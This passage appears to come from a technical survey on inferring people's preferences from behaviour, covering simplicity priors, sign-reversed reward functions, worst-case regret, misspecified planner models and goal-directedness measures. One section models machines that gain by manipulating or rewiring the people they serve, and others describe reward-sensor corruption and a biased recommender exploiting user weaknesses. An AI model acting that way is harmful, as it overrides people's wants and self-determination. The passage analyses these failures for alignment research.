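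Shah also argued that if $N$ different pairs are about as complex as the intended one, the chance that the intended one is the simplest is about $1/N$. Kokotajlo replied that being about as complex isn't enough, because a search for the shortest program would never choose a theory with a needless twist that makes it longer. This answers the sign reversal if the reversed version is longer. But some rivals aren't twisted versions of the intended pair. In the salad and cake example, the tempted person and the guilty person each have two preferences and one tendency that interferes with them. Their programs would be almost the same length, so small details of the programming language would decide between them. The explanation that the person simply likes cake is shorter than both, because its planner needs no such tendency. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the same point about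 people in general, since the simplest explanation of their behaviour is that they are always fully rational, which nobody believes.

Kokotajlo doubts that simplicity is enough, partly because a very short program might generate someone's policy in a way that has nothing to do with their mind. The program could simulate a universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings eventually simulate ours and write out the person's policy in giant letters. It would run until the letters appeared and then read them. This would take an extremely long time, so Kokotajlo thinks a measure that includes running time would suit finite minds better. Shah wasn't much more confident in that measure. Kokotajlo also expects better theories of the brain to divide it into many parts rather than a planner and a reward function. People would then have to argue about which parts a machine should serve and which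 it should improve on.

One of his examples does support simplicity. Someone claims to care about the poor but gives little, gives it conspicuously, and chooses ineffective charities. They may care and have a separate excuse for each failure, or they may want other people to think they care. Both explanations fit, and many people would treat the simplicity of the second as evidence for it. But simplicity helps here only because both explanations already describe a fairly normal person. Nobody comparing them would consider the possibility that the person has no desires and just happens to behave this way.

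### Counting the bits in a sign reversal

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from Proposition 8 that complexity "fails to distinguish between a reasonable human reward function and its negative". Kokotajlo replied that this would make Occam's razor useless everywhere, because any theory has an inverted version in which the changes cancel out. Counting bits shows how much of their claim is correct.

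Suppose the reversed pair takes $k$ more bits than the intended one. Both pairs give every possible observation $D$ the same probability, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence,

$$\frac{P(p,R \mid D)}{P(-p,-R \mid D)} = 2^k \times \frac{P(D \mid p,R)}{P(D \mid -p,-R)} = 2^k \times 1.$$

The table shows the result if these two pairs are the only candidates.

| Extra bits for the reversed pair | Odds for the intended pair | Probability of the reversed pair |
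|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1 to 256 | 99.6% |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 33% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.1% |
| 20 | about a million to 1 | 0.0001% |
| 500 | about $3 \times 10^{150}$ to 1 | effectively zero |

By the Python estimate, the reversal could add as much as 500 bits to the program. Armstrong and Mindermann would still call two such pairs comparable in complexity, but a simplicity prior would give the intended one practically all of the probability. The claim that the prior can't distinguish them is therefore too strong, because two programs can differ in length by a small proportion and still have hugely different probabilities.

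Proposition 8 limits the size of $k$ but not its sign, so $k$ can also be negative. For someone whose only aim is to avoid headaches, the intended reward function is minus the number of hours with a headache, and the planner picks the option with the highest reward. In the reversed pair, the reward function is the number of hours with a headache, and the planner picks the option with the lowest reward. If the language has equally short commands for "highest" and "lowest", the reversed pair is one character shorter because it needs no minus sign. At eight bits per character, the prior then favours the reversed pair by 256 to 1, even though that pair implies that the person wants headaches and always picks the option with the fewest hours of them. If the language has a command only for "highest", the reversed planner needs a minus sign too, so the two pairs are the same length and the prior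 favours neither.

A simplicity prior can thus make one direction of someone's preferences far more probable than the other for reasons that have nothing to do with that person. The odds depend on how the language expresses rewards, and the person's behaviour can never change them. The same is true when the probabilities of a reward function $R$ and its negative are each summed over all planners. Every pair containing $R$ has a partner containing $-R$ whose complexity is within $c$ bits of its own, so the totals can differ by a factor of up to $2^c$ in either direction.

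It would be more sensible to assume outright that people don't systematically aim for what they least want. But Armstrong doubts such rules because too many wrong pairs would still fit them, and that doubt applies here too. He told Kokotajlo that anyone who added enough information to exclude the remaining wrong pairs would essentially have written out the intended pair by hand.

Even a proof of the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis would not explain why the simplest pair should be the right one. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) finds no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. It quotes a 2025 defence of Occam's razor by Sterkenburg that doesn't rely on this belief and instead uses statistical learning theory to justify the razor as a means of learning from examples how to predict new cases well. Compatible pairs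 all predict a person's behaviour equally well, so this kind of defence gives no reason to prefer the simplest. Choosing it anyway requires the normative assumption that a person's real goals are the ones in the shortest description of their behaviour.

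## What happens when a machine acts on the wrong pair

A machine that has adopted the wrong planner-reward pair still predicts the person perfectly, but it does harm when it acts on the person's behalf. The amount of harm depends partly on how wrong the pair is and partly on what the machine can change.

### The worst case

Suppose a machine must serve someone either salad or cake, once, without knowing which they want, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. If it is certain to serve cake, the person might value salad at 1 and cake at −1, and so lose 2, the largest possible loss. Serving salad carries the same risk with the values swapped. Choosing by a fair coin flip makes the expected loss half the gap between the two rewards, so it is at most 1. No other method guarantees a smaller expected loss, because if the machine favours one dish, a person with the strongest possible preference for the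 other loses more than 1 on average.

Armstrong and Mindermann extend this to any environment with a result from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. For every policy $\pi$ that the machine might follow,

$$\max_{R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \max_{\pi',\, R}\, \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R).$$

In other words, some reward function makes the machine's regret at least half as large as regret can ever be. The proof pairs a reward function with its negative. Let $R$ be the reward function with the largest gap $G$ between the returns of the best and worst policies. The best return under $-R$ is minus the worst return under $R$, so

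$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) + \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \big(\max V_R - V_R^{\pi}\big) + \big(V_R^{\pi} - \min V_R\big) = G.$$

If two numbers add up to $G$, at least one of them must be $G/2$ or more. Without assumptions about the planner, we can't rule out either $R$ or $-R$ by watching the person.

Losing half is also the most favourable case. With ten dishes, of which the person might like only one, choosing at random can lose 1.8 on average out of a possible 2. A machine that never randomises can lose the full amount if it has at least two options in each state, because the person's reward might be −1 for whatever the machine does and 1 for every alternative. Armstrong and Mindermann consider only policies without randomness, so the worst-case regret in their setting is the maximum possible.

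The bound holds only if rewards are limited in size. In an example from *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), rewards have no limit and the worst-case loss is infinite for every policy. A machine that tried to minimise this loss would have no reason to prefer one policy to another.

None of this makes the worst case likely. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot that short-circuits its reward sensor by standing in the shower, which gives it the highest possible reading. If it leaves the shower to bake cakes, the reading for cakes might be the corrupt one. The robot can do better only with an assumption about which states are corrupt, such as a list of trustworthy states and a limit on how many of the others are corrupt. Even then, they found that agents that reason carefully about the corruption can have nearly maximal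 regret. Their partial remedy is *quantilisation*, choosing at random among the options that look good instead of taking the one that looks best. It works when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

### Making the person easier to satisfy

A machine can also raise its estimate of someone's reward by changing the person. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative adverts and then infer from the purchases that people love the products. In an appendix they model more extreme versions, such as drug injections and coercive brain surgery, by adding a switch to every state.

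The machine sets the switch once, at the start. If the switch is off, the person behaves as usual, which in the basic model means rationally pursuing a reward function $R$. If it is on, the person behaves like a perfect maximiser of a different reward function, $R_{\text{new}}$, which the machine chooses. The switch affects only the person's behaviour.

The model allows two planners and two reward functions. One planner is always rational. The other is rational while the switch is off, but while it is on, ignores rewards and produces the new behaviour. One reward function is always $R$, and the other changes from $R$ to $R_{\text{new}}$ when the switch is on. Three of the four pairs fit the behaviour. The exception is the always rational planner with the unchanging $R$, which wrongly predicts that the switch makes no difference.

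| Planner with the switch on | Reward function with the switch on | What the switch did |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | $R_{\text{new}}$ | Gave the person new wants, which they pursue well |
| Ignores rewards | $R_{\text{new}}$ | Took over the person's behaviour, which happens to suit their new wants |
| Ignores rewards | $R$ | Took over the person's behaviour and left their wants as they were |

For brain surgery, most people would choose the last row. Suppose the machine mostly agrees, but gives a small probability $\varepsilon$ to the person really having new wants. If it leaves the person alone, the expected return is $V_R^{*}$. If it turns the switch on, the expected return is

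$$\varepsilon\, V^{*}_{R_{\text{new}}} + (1-\varepsilon)\, V_R^{\pi_{\text{new}}},$$

where $\pi_{\text{new}}$ is the behaviour that the machine has installed. The machine gains whenever this is larger than $V_R^{*}$.

Suppose someone loves hill walking. Given the local weather, a day's walking is worth 0.6 to them on average, and a day of television 0.5. The machine could turn them into someone for whom television is worth 1 every day. The change would have an expected value of $\varepsilon + 0.5(1-\varepsilon)$, which is more than 0.6 only if $\varepsilon$ is above 20%. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which a huge reward makes up for a tiny probability. But with rewards capped at 1, unlikely new wants are worth installing only if the new behaviour is just slightly worse by the person's old standards.

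Unfortunately, the machine can choose new wants that don't reduce the person's old reward. It could make the person adore walking in any weather, so that every walk is worth 1. They would still walk every day, which is worth 0.6 by their old reward function, so the expected value is $0.6 + 0.4\varepsilon$. This beats leaving them alone for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. The same method works on anyone who doesn't already receive the maximum reward at every step, because the machine can keep their behaviour the same and give them a reward of 1 for it. Armstrong and Mindermann call it very plausible that the machine can gain by overriding a rational person, but in their model it nearly always can.

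Overriding a person, in this model, means putting them in a situation where their behaviour has high regret by their original reward function. This definition doesn't count the walker who now loves rain as overridden, because the walker's regret is zero. It also has no natural default. Leaving an irrational person alone can count as overriding them, because their ordinary behaviour has high regret, while rewiring them to pursue their own goals perfectly does not. A machine following this model to avoid overriding the student who cares about the deadline but misjudges the time should therefore alter the student's mind.

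Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the model doesn't yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination". It can't, because $R$ doesn't depend on the switch, so nobody in the model can object to being altered. A penalty for using the switch would be easy to add, but deciding which influences to penalise, from surgery to a persuasive advert to good advice, would require a normative assumption.

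### Learning the biases first

If goals and biases together explain behaviour, a machine could learn people's biases first and then use them to work out the goals. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that this order is dangerous. A machine with goals of its own that has learned only people's weaknesses has to exploit them, whereas one that has learned only what people want has to offer them something they want in exchange for their cooperation.

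They illustrate this with a simulated video recommender that picks one of 1,000 new videos each day and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Let $\Delta_R$ be the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. The probability that the user finishes the video is

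$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}.$$

The user gets zero benefit from doing something else. Their own benefit from watching is $10 - 100\,\Delta_R^2$, which depends only on how closely what they watch matches their preferences.

A recommender with full information about the user got about 77% of its videos watched but left the user worse off, with an average benefit of −2.4. Gorman and Armstrong compared it with a recommender that always picked the video the user would like best. Users finished only about 46% of that recommender's choices, but their average benefit was about 3. Among the recommenders designed only to get videos watched, the one given the user's preferences at the start did the least harm. The one given the user's irrationalities did more harm at first than one given no information. As they learned, all of them moved towards the results of the fully informed recommender.

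Ignorance probably did less harm because a recommender with no information picks videos that suit an average user, including an average user's tastes. A recommender that knows the user's weaknesses gives up some of that fit with the user's tastes to exploit those weaknesses. But the simulation's assumptions largely build in its conclusion, because preferences and irrationalities affect watching equally and only preferences count towards the user's benefit. The simulation also concerns machines that aren't trying to help, whereas a machine that is trying to help still needs a model of the person's mistakes.

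Gorman and Armstrong also make a claim about information, which they attribute to Armstrong and Mindermann:

$$H(R, p) > H(\pi).$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure in bits of an observer's uncertainty. The claim is usually true, but Armstrong and Mindermann didn't prove it. Since the pair determines the policy,

$$H(R,p) = H(\pi) + H(R,p \mid \pi),$$

where the last term is the uncertainty about the pair that remains once the observer knows the policy. It is positive if the observer thinks that more than one compatible pair is possible, and zero otherwise. In the salad and cake world with 81 reward functions and $4^{81}$ planners, all equally likely, the pair has an entropy of about 168 bits and the policy only 2. Entropy depends on what the observer believes, whereas Armstrong and Mindermann's unproved conjecture is about the length of programs.

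Gorman and Armstrong also assume that anyone who knows the planner and the policy can deduce the reward function. In the salad and cake world, knowing both would typically leave about 20 of the 81 reward functions. They concede in a footnote that the deduction isn't guaranteed, and they set aside preferences that could never affect what anyone does. Anyone who knows the planner and the reward function can always deduce the policy, because $p(R) = \pi$. A machine that already knows someone's biases therefore can't learn their preferences without also learning to predict them, which makes it better able to manipulate them.

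### Which small errors are harmless

A realistic machine's planner model would be roughly right but still wrong in places. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. They used two criteria for the inferred reward function. The strict one requires it to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward function, and the looser one only requires it to have the same best policies.

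By the strict standard, noisy rationality tolerates one kind of error, a wrong value of $\beta$. If a student works on 92% of evenings and the true $\beta$ is 10, working is worth 0.25 more than resting. A machine that assumes $\beta = 5$ infers a difference of 0.5. All the rewards it infers are double the true ones, but their ranking stays the same.

By the looser standard, noisy rationality tolerates any planner that, in each state, has some chance of taking every action and is most likely to take the best one. The student could work on 92% of evenings or on 55%, for any reason, and the machine would still correctly infer that working is best. The planning fallacy breaks this condition because it makes the easy pace the most likely choice when the hard pace is better. A model of perfect optimality tolerates no errors by either standard.

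None of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that nearly correct values do not guarantee nearly correct results, contrary to what they had presumed in 2022. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, for the same ranking of policies, to 1, for opposite rankings. However small the error in the discount factor or transition function, for some reward functions the resulting distance is about 0.5 or more, which they call very large.

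A variation on the student's case shows how this can happen. Suppose a day on track is worth 100, an evening's work costs 89.75, and the student believes that work always puts the paper on track. With $\gamma = 0.9$, working seems to the student to be worth $90 - 89.75 = 0.25$ more than resting, so the student again works on 92% of evenings. But work succeeds only 99% of the time, so its real advantage is $89.1 - 89.75 = -0.65$, and the student would be better off resting. Suppose a machine is given the true 99% and the value of a day on track, but assumes that the student also knows the 99%. It infers that an evening's work costs only $89.1 - 0.25 = 88.85$ and recommends that the student keep working.

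With the original rewards of 0.5 for a day on track and −0.2 for an evening's work, the same overconfidence would be harmless. The real advantage of working would be about 0.246 instead of 0.25, so the machine's advice would still be right. A small error about beliefs is dangerous when large positive and negative rewards almost cancel out.

Skalse and Abate also proved that a tiny error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. This holds for noisy rationality and every other planner model whose output changes smoothly with the rewards. Suppose one student gains 0.001 from an evening's work and another loses 0.001. At $\beta = 10$ they work on 50.25% and 49.75% of evenings, so an observer could easily confuse them even though they want opposite things. But bad advice would leave either of them only 0.001 worse off per evening. The distance measure doesn't account for how much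 is at stake, so the result is less worrying for a machine that stays in the same environment than for one that moves somewhere with higher stakes.

### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful conclusion, though they too began with a negative result. When actions are continuous, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible person whose reward function the machine gets badly wrong, even though that person differs only slightly from the assumed model in every state and for every reward function. Their proof constructs this person by altering the model at exactly the actions in the data. In one example, the person is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose from a very narrow range around the single observed action, but only for a small set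 of reward functions. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist.

Their positive result assumes that the true and assumed planners are both *strongly log-concave*, which roughly means that raising the reward for something never makes a person less inclined to choose it. If $\theta$ stands for the numbers that define the reward function, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^{*} \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\, D.$$

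The left side is the average squared error in the inferred numbers. On the right, $D$ measures how much the model's predictions differ from the person's behaviour in the states the person visits, and $c$ measures how strongly log-concave the planners are. A better model therefore lowers the limit on the error. But the log-concavity condition fails even in a simple navigation problem that Hong and colleagues describe.

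The limit can also be too loose to be useful. The paper's formula limits how large $D$ can be when the machine has the wrong discount factor. With two actions and rewards of up to 1, mistaking 0.9 for 0.89 allows a $D$ of up to about 3.6. The difference between a student who works on 92% of evenings and one who rests on 92% of them is only about 2.1.

The errors that Hong and colleagues measured in simulations were much less erratic. Small differences between the model and the behaviour always came with small errors in the inferred reward. In three small grid worlds, the simulated people were short-sighted or overestimated their control over events. In Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the simulated players misjudged the engine or were still learning.

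Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward became more accurate as the researchers shifted the machine's model of the players from near-perfect play towards the imitation.

In these experiments the machine had to infer only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. Hong and colleagues also assumed that perfect data would identify the reward function, which Skalse and Abate say is rarely true. The two sets of results are therefore compatible. If a machine already has almost all the information about what someone wants, a slightly wrong planner does little damage. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible reward functions, but this helps only if the true one is still among them.

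Ignoring a bias altogether can do a lot of harm even in simple settings. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan compared a machine that was given a simulated person's actual bias with one that always assumed noisy rationality. The harm from the wrong assumption was much larger than the differences between one bias and another. In one grid world, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a better one further away. The machine that assumes noisy rationality concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

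The fitting process may not reveal that the machine has the wrong pair. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that a method assuming noisy rationality still returns a definite reward function when the person isn't noisily rational, but that function may not be the person's own.

Villin and colleagues prove a more reassuring result in an appendix to their 2026 paper. Given enough data, the reward function inferred from a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the goal carries over to new environments about as well as the demonstrator's own. But they assume that a reward function close to the true one fully explains the demonstrator's behaviour. The overconfident student shows how this can fail, because the advice is wrong even though the inferred burden of an evening's work is only 1% too low.

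Even a nearly perfect reward function can be dangerous if a machine pursues it hard enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that controls two railway switches as two trains approach. People value a crash at 0 and the other three possible outcomes at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. A machine that agrees on those three but values the crash at 1 will crash the trains.

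Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no outcome perfect, limiting how often the machine may disagree with them rules out such disasters only when the limit is zero. Twenty switches have about a million settings, and a wrong value for one setting could be enough to cause a disaster. The theorem shows that a disastrous error is possible, but not how likely it is. Cross and colleagues suggest limiting how hard machines optimise, for instance by quantilisation, in which a machine chooses at random from the options it rates highest. If it chose from the top 1% of the million settings and had misjudged only one, it would pick that one about once in 10,000 tries.

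## Assuming competence and learning a person's biases

A machine could start with a limited range of planners, rather than a single one, and use the person's behaviour to choose among them. Theorem 1 allows this, but what the machine infers depends on which planners the range includes. Researchers have limited the planner's biases to a list of documented ones, or required the planner to be reasonably good at getting what the person wants. These limits are normative assumptions, and each would misdescribe some people.

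### A list of known biases

The program that analysed simulated people's choices between vegetarian cafés and doughnut shops is an early example. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) were concerned about cases like someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. They therefore gave their program a planner with adjustable settings for what the person believes about which restaurants are open, how noisy the person's choices are, and how the person discounts the future. The program calculates how probable each combination of settings and preferences is, given the route the person took.

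The discounting is *hyperbolic*, which means that a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its value. With $k = 1$ per day, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 counts as only $55. Thirty days ahead, the $100 counts as about $3.23 and the $110 as about $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum but takes the smaller one when the day comes. Evans and colleagues allowed for two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A *naive* person expects to stick to the plan, while a *sophisticated* person foresees the change of mind and may take a longer route to avoid walking past the temptation.

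Suppose the nearest doughnut shop is three steps away. A café is six steps away in another direction, and the route to it reaches a second branch of the same doughnut shop at the fourth step. Someone heads for the café but ends up in the second branch. With $k = 1$, a naive person would set off for the café only if it was worth more than 1.75 times as much as a doughnut, and would give in one step from the second branch only if the café was worth less than twice as much. Temptation therefore explains this walk only if the person's preferences fall in that narrow range. Other explanations don't require such precise preferences. For example, the person may not have known about the nearer branch, or may like the second one better.

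Evans and colleagues compared the program's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 120 people saw a walker known to be well informed who had gone to the café twice before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or took a detour to avoid it. In another, 71 people saw a single walk without this background and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned mistaken beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and their three most common explanations for each walk were also the program's top three.

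In the last experiment, a walker had chosen doughnuts twice and the café once, taking the longer route on the café visit. A program that assumes noisy rationality infers that the walker prefers doughnuts. The program with biases gave a 59% probability that the walker prefers the café, and 54% of 50 people also judged that the walker prefers it. A sample of 50 is too small to distinguish 54% from an even split. The result suggests that people don't simply count visits, but it is weak evidence that most people would infer a preference for the café, as the program did.

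The program leaves out the discounting when it reports what someone wants. This treats the pull of a nearby doughnut as a mistake and the undiscounted value of the meal as the person's real preference. That is reasonable for a smoker who wants to quit, but wrong for someone who plans on salad, smells warm doughnuts, and is glad to have changed their mind. The program would also misinterpret anyone whose bias isn't on its list, such as a person who follows the crowd into whichever restaurant is busiest. It would have to attribute that behaviour to taste, false beliefs or noise.

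### Learning the planner from examples

Nobody has a complete list of human biases. Shah and colleagues tested whether a program could learn them from behaviour, assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and outputs a policy. A program can adjust either the network or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the policy matches the person's behaviour.

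They built one algorithm for each of the two assumptions that exclude the sign-reversed pair. The first algorithm is given the person's rewards in some of the tasks, learns the planner from those tasks, and uses it to infer the rewards in the others. The second is given no rewards and assumes that the person is close to optimal. It first trains the network to imitate a perfectly rational planner, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to match the person's behaviour. Because the network starts out rational, the planner it learns tends to be fairly rational too.

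The tasks took place on random grids of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried a reward or a penalty. Moves sometimes slipped sideways. Of the six types of simulated demonstrator, one was optimal, two discounted hyperbolically (one naive and one sophisticated), one was short-sighted, and one was overconfident and one underconfident that a move would go as intended. Each type also had a noisy version. The algorithms received 8,000 demonstrations, and the first algorithm knew the rewards for 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues then planned optimally for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the best possible true reward the resulting plans achieved. The table averages their results over the types.

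| Method | Six types without noise | Six noisy types | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimality | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| First algorithm (some rewards known) | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Second algorithm (starts out rational) | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Second algorithm without the rational start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
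| Exact planner that assumes optimality | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

Learning the planner worked better overall than assuming one, but nearly all the improvement over assuming optimality came from the noisy demonstrators. When demonstrators had a systematic bias but no noise, the network that assumed optimality did about as well on average as either learning algorithm. The first algorithm scored about 91% against that network's 87% on the two hyperbolic discounters, but 82% against 88% on the overconfident type.

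Using the network instead of an exact planner also reduced the reward recovered. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, while the two learning algorithms recovered 86.9% and 88.5%. The network approximates a standard planning method in which each round of calculation carries information about a reward roughly one square further. It runs for only ten rounds, but many routes across the grid are longer than ten squares. The program infers rewards by working backwards through this network, so the network's planning errors cause errors in its estimate of what the person wants.

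Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning the biases. That is true for the demonstrators without noise, but over all twelve, both learning algorithms beat the exact planner, which didn't account for noise and scored below 10% on two of the noisy types. An exact planner with an adjustable noise level would be a fairer comparison, but they didn't test one.

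They also measured how well each method predicted the demonstrators' moves after the walls had changed. For the optimal demonstrator, the second algorithm without its rational start predicted best, getting 72.4% of moves right, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The exact planner got only 25.7% of moves right, yet it recovered nearly all the reward. Several moves are often equally good, which lowers every method's accuracy. Even so, choosing the method with the best predictions would have meant choosing one that learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted.

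Both algorithms would fail for some real people. The first learns how someone plans when their goal is known, so it would misjudge an accountant who is meticulous with clients' money and careless with their own. The second would misjudge a gambler who loses most of their wages every week and hates it. Someone who plans close to optimally would gamble like that only if they enjoyed it enough to make up for the losses.

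### Scoring a goal by how hard it is to achieve

An observer can also assume competence without specifying any planner. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Vanessa Kosoy (2023) proposes a way to measure how justified it is to describe a policy as pursuing a given goal. The measure depends on how hard it would be to achieve the goal as well as the person did. If almost any simple program would have done as well, the behaviour is poor evidence that the person was pursuing that goal. The measure also penalises complicated goals, so contrived goals score lower.

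Let $V_U^{\pi}$ be how well a policy $\pi$ does by a utility function $U$, which plays the same role here as a reward function added up over time. When the environment is known, the score is

$$g(\pi, U) = \min_{\pi' :\, V_U^{\pi'} \ge V_U^{\pi}} K(\pi') \;-\; K(U).$$

The first term is the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the person, and the second is the length of the shortest program for the goal. A variant replaces the first term with a probability. It draws policies at random, with shorter programs more likely, and asks how often they match the person:

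$$-\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'}\big[V_U^{\pi'} \ge V_U^{\pi}\big] \;-\; K(U).$$

If one random policy in a thousand does as well as the person, the first term is about 10 bits.

Program length alone is not enough for this purpose. Given unlimited time, a short program can try every policy in a finite world and keep the one that does best by $U$. The shortest successful program is then never much longer than the descriptions of the goal and the world, so even a brilliant person would get a low score for every goal. In Kosoy's full definition, the person doesn't know which environment they are in, and it could be any that a program can describe. No program can compute the best policy for that problem, so scores have no upper limit. Kosoy expects a realistic version to use a different measure of complexity suited to limited computing power.

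Suppose that such a measure exists and that someone solves a difficult puzzle. It takes 500 bits to state what counts as a solution. Once running time is included, the simplest program that solves the puzzle measures 2,000 bits, and so does the simplest program that produces the person's moves. Ignoring small constants, the scores are as follows.

| Candidate goal | Cheapest way to do as well | Cost of stating the goal | Score |
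|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the puzzle | 2,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Nothing (the indifferent pair) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Make exactly these moves (the greedy pair) | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Avoid exactly these moves (the greedy pair's negative) | 0 | 2,000 | −2,000 |
| Leave the puzzle unsolved (the reversed intended pair) | 0 | 500 | −500 |

If the person wants nothing, every policy does equally well, so there is no achievement to explain. If they want to make exactly these moves, a program has to reproduce the moves to do as well, but stating the goal also requires describing them, so the complexity of the program and the complexity of the goal cancel out. The person did as badly as possible by the goals in the last two rows, so any program would do at least as well.

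This is a clear improvement on choosing the simplest pair, where small details of the programming language could determine whether a goal or its reverse was chosen. Here the gap between solving the puzzle and leaving it unsolved is 2,000 bits, far more than any ordinary change of language would shift it.

The penalty for complicated goals is essential. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) describes a related measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, which is based on how well the hypothesis that something is optimising a given goal predicts its behaviour. If an observer used only this measure to choose among all possible goals, no goal could score higher than doing exactly what the person does. In the variant of Kosoy's score, the random draw also has to favour short programs. Suppose the person's solution is a list of 10,000 moves, each left or right. If every such list were equally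 likely, the goal of making exactly these moves would score 8,000 instead of zero.

The salad and cake example shows the assumption about people built into the score. That world has only four policies, so the simplest approach is to treat them as equally likely and ignore the number of bits needed to state each goal. By the rewards of someone who likes cake, one policy in four does at least as well as "plan salad, eat cake", which gives 2 bits. The fraction is two in four for the guilty person, which gives 1 bit, and three in four for someone who wants to eat healthily, which gives about 0.4 bits. The first term therefore favours the explanation that the person simply likes cake.

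In general, the score assumes that people want the things they are unusually good at getting. An insomniac may want sleep more than anything, yet get less of it than someone following almost any simple routine. A bookkeeper who is bored by the job but excellent at it would appear to care deeply about balanced books.

### Mistakes as a shortage of thought

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* instead attributes irrational behaviour to a combination of limited computing power or information, errors that disappear as a person learns, and random noise. Kosoy's evidence is that people recognise irrational behaviour as irrational, and usually behave differently once they learn about it. If so, irrationality is not part of what people want.

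This is close to *resource rationality*, the idea that people decide as well as they can with limited time, memory and attention. Shah and colleagues mention a version of it in which many biases are shortcuts that produce reasonably good decisions with little computation. Their short-sighted demonstrator, which plans only a few steps ahead, is a crude example. Resource rationality gives a principled definition of a mistake as something the person would do differently if they could think for longer.

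A chess player's blunder fits this definition well. The player wanted to win, didn't look far enough ahead, and would take the move back after seeing the reply. The smoker who wishes to quit fits the definition badly, because the smoker has usually thought about quitting at length and still smokes. Kosoy acknowledges that the theory may need to be extended to cover people who resemble several agents in one body or whose preferences shift over time, but suspects that such people may behave much like a single agent.

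Kosoy points out that the method has a built-in difficulty even for very capable people. An observer can expect to infer someone's goal more or less perfectly only as that person's score approaches infinity. A person with an infinite score would already be optimal, so a machine could not improve on their decisions. If the score is finite, the machine could do better, but errors in the inferred goal may cancel what it gains by pursuing that goal more skilfully. Kosoy proposes giving the machine another advantage, such as faster computers or better sensors.

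An infinite score also might not determine the goal. Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is ideal for two utility functions, the functions must be essentially equivalent. According to a later note on the same page, the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions might be true. Kosoy doesn't expect a stable answer for things with low scores, since there is no standard way to assign a utility function to a rock. That seems right for the rock and for Armstrong's two-button agent. Nobody has calculated a person's score, so we don't know how high it would be.

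### People who are still learning

Someone may be bad at getting what they want at first but improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies what an observer can infer from such a person. In one example, a film recommender serves a user who is still finding out which films they like. The user experiences how good each film is, while the recommender sees only the user's choices.

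Their first model assumes very little about how the user learns, only that the user's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero over time, which researchers call *no-regret* learning. A recommender can then do nearly as well as the user by suggesting whatever the user chose last time. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the recommender's total regret is at most 1 more than the user's.

But the recommender may never learn how much the user likes anything else. Suppose the user picks a thriller every evening from the start. Perhaps they love thrillers and get nothing from other films, or like all films equally. Their regret is zero in both cases. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an example like this to prove that no algorithm can guarantee that its average error about the rewards will shrink, however long it observes the user. Assuming eventual competence rules out the sign-reversed pair, because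 a no-regret learner can't keep choosing what they like least, but the user could still be indifferent. If thrillers became unavailable, the recommender would have no basis for suggesting something else.

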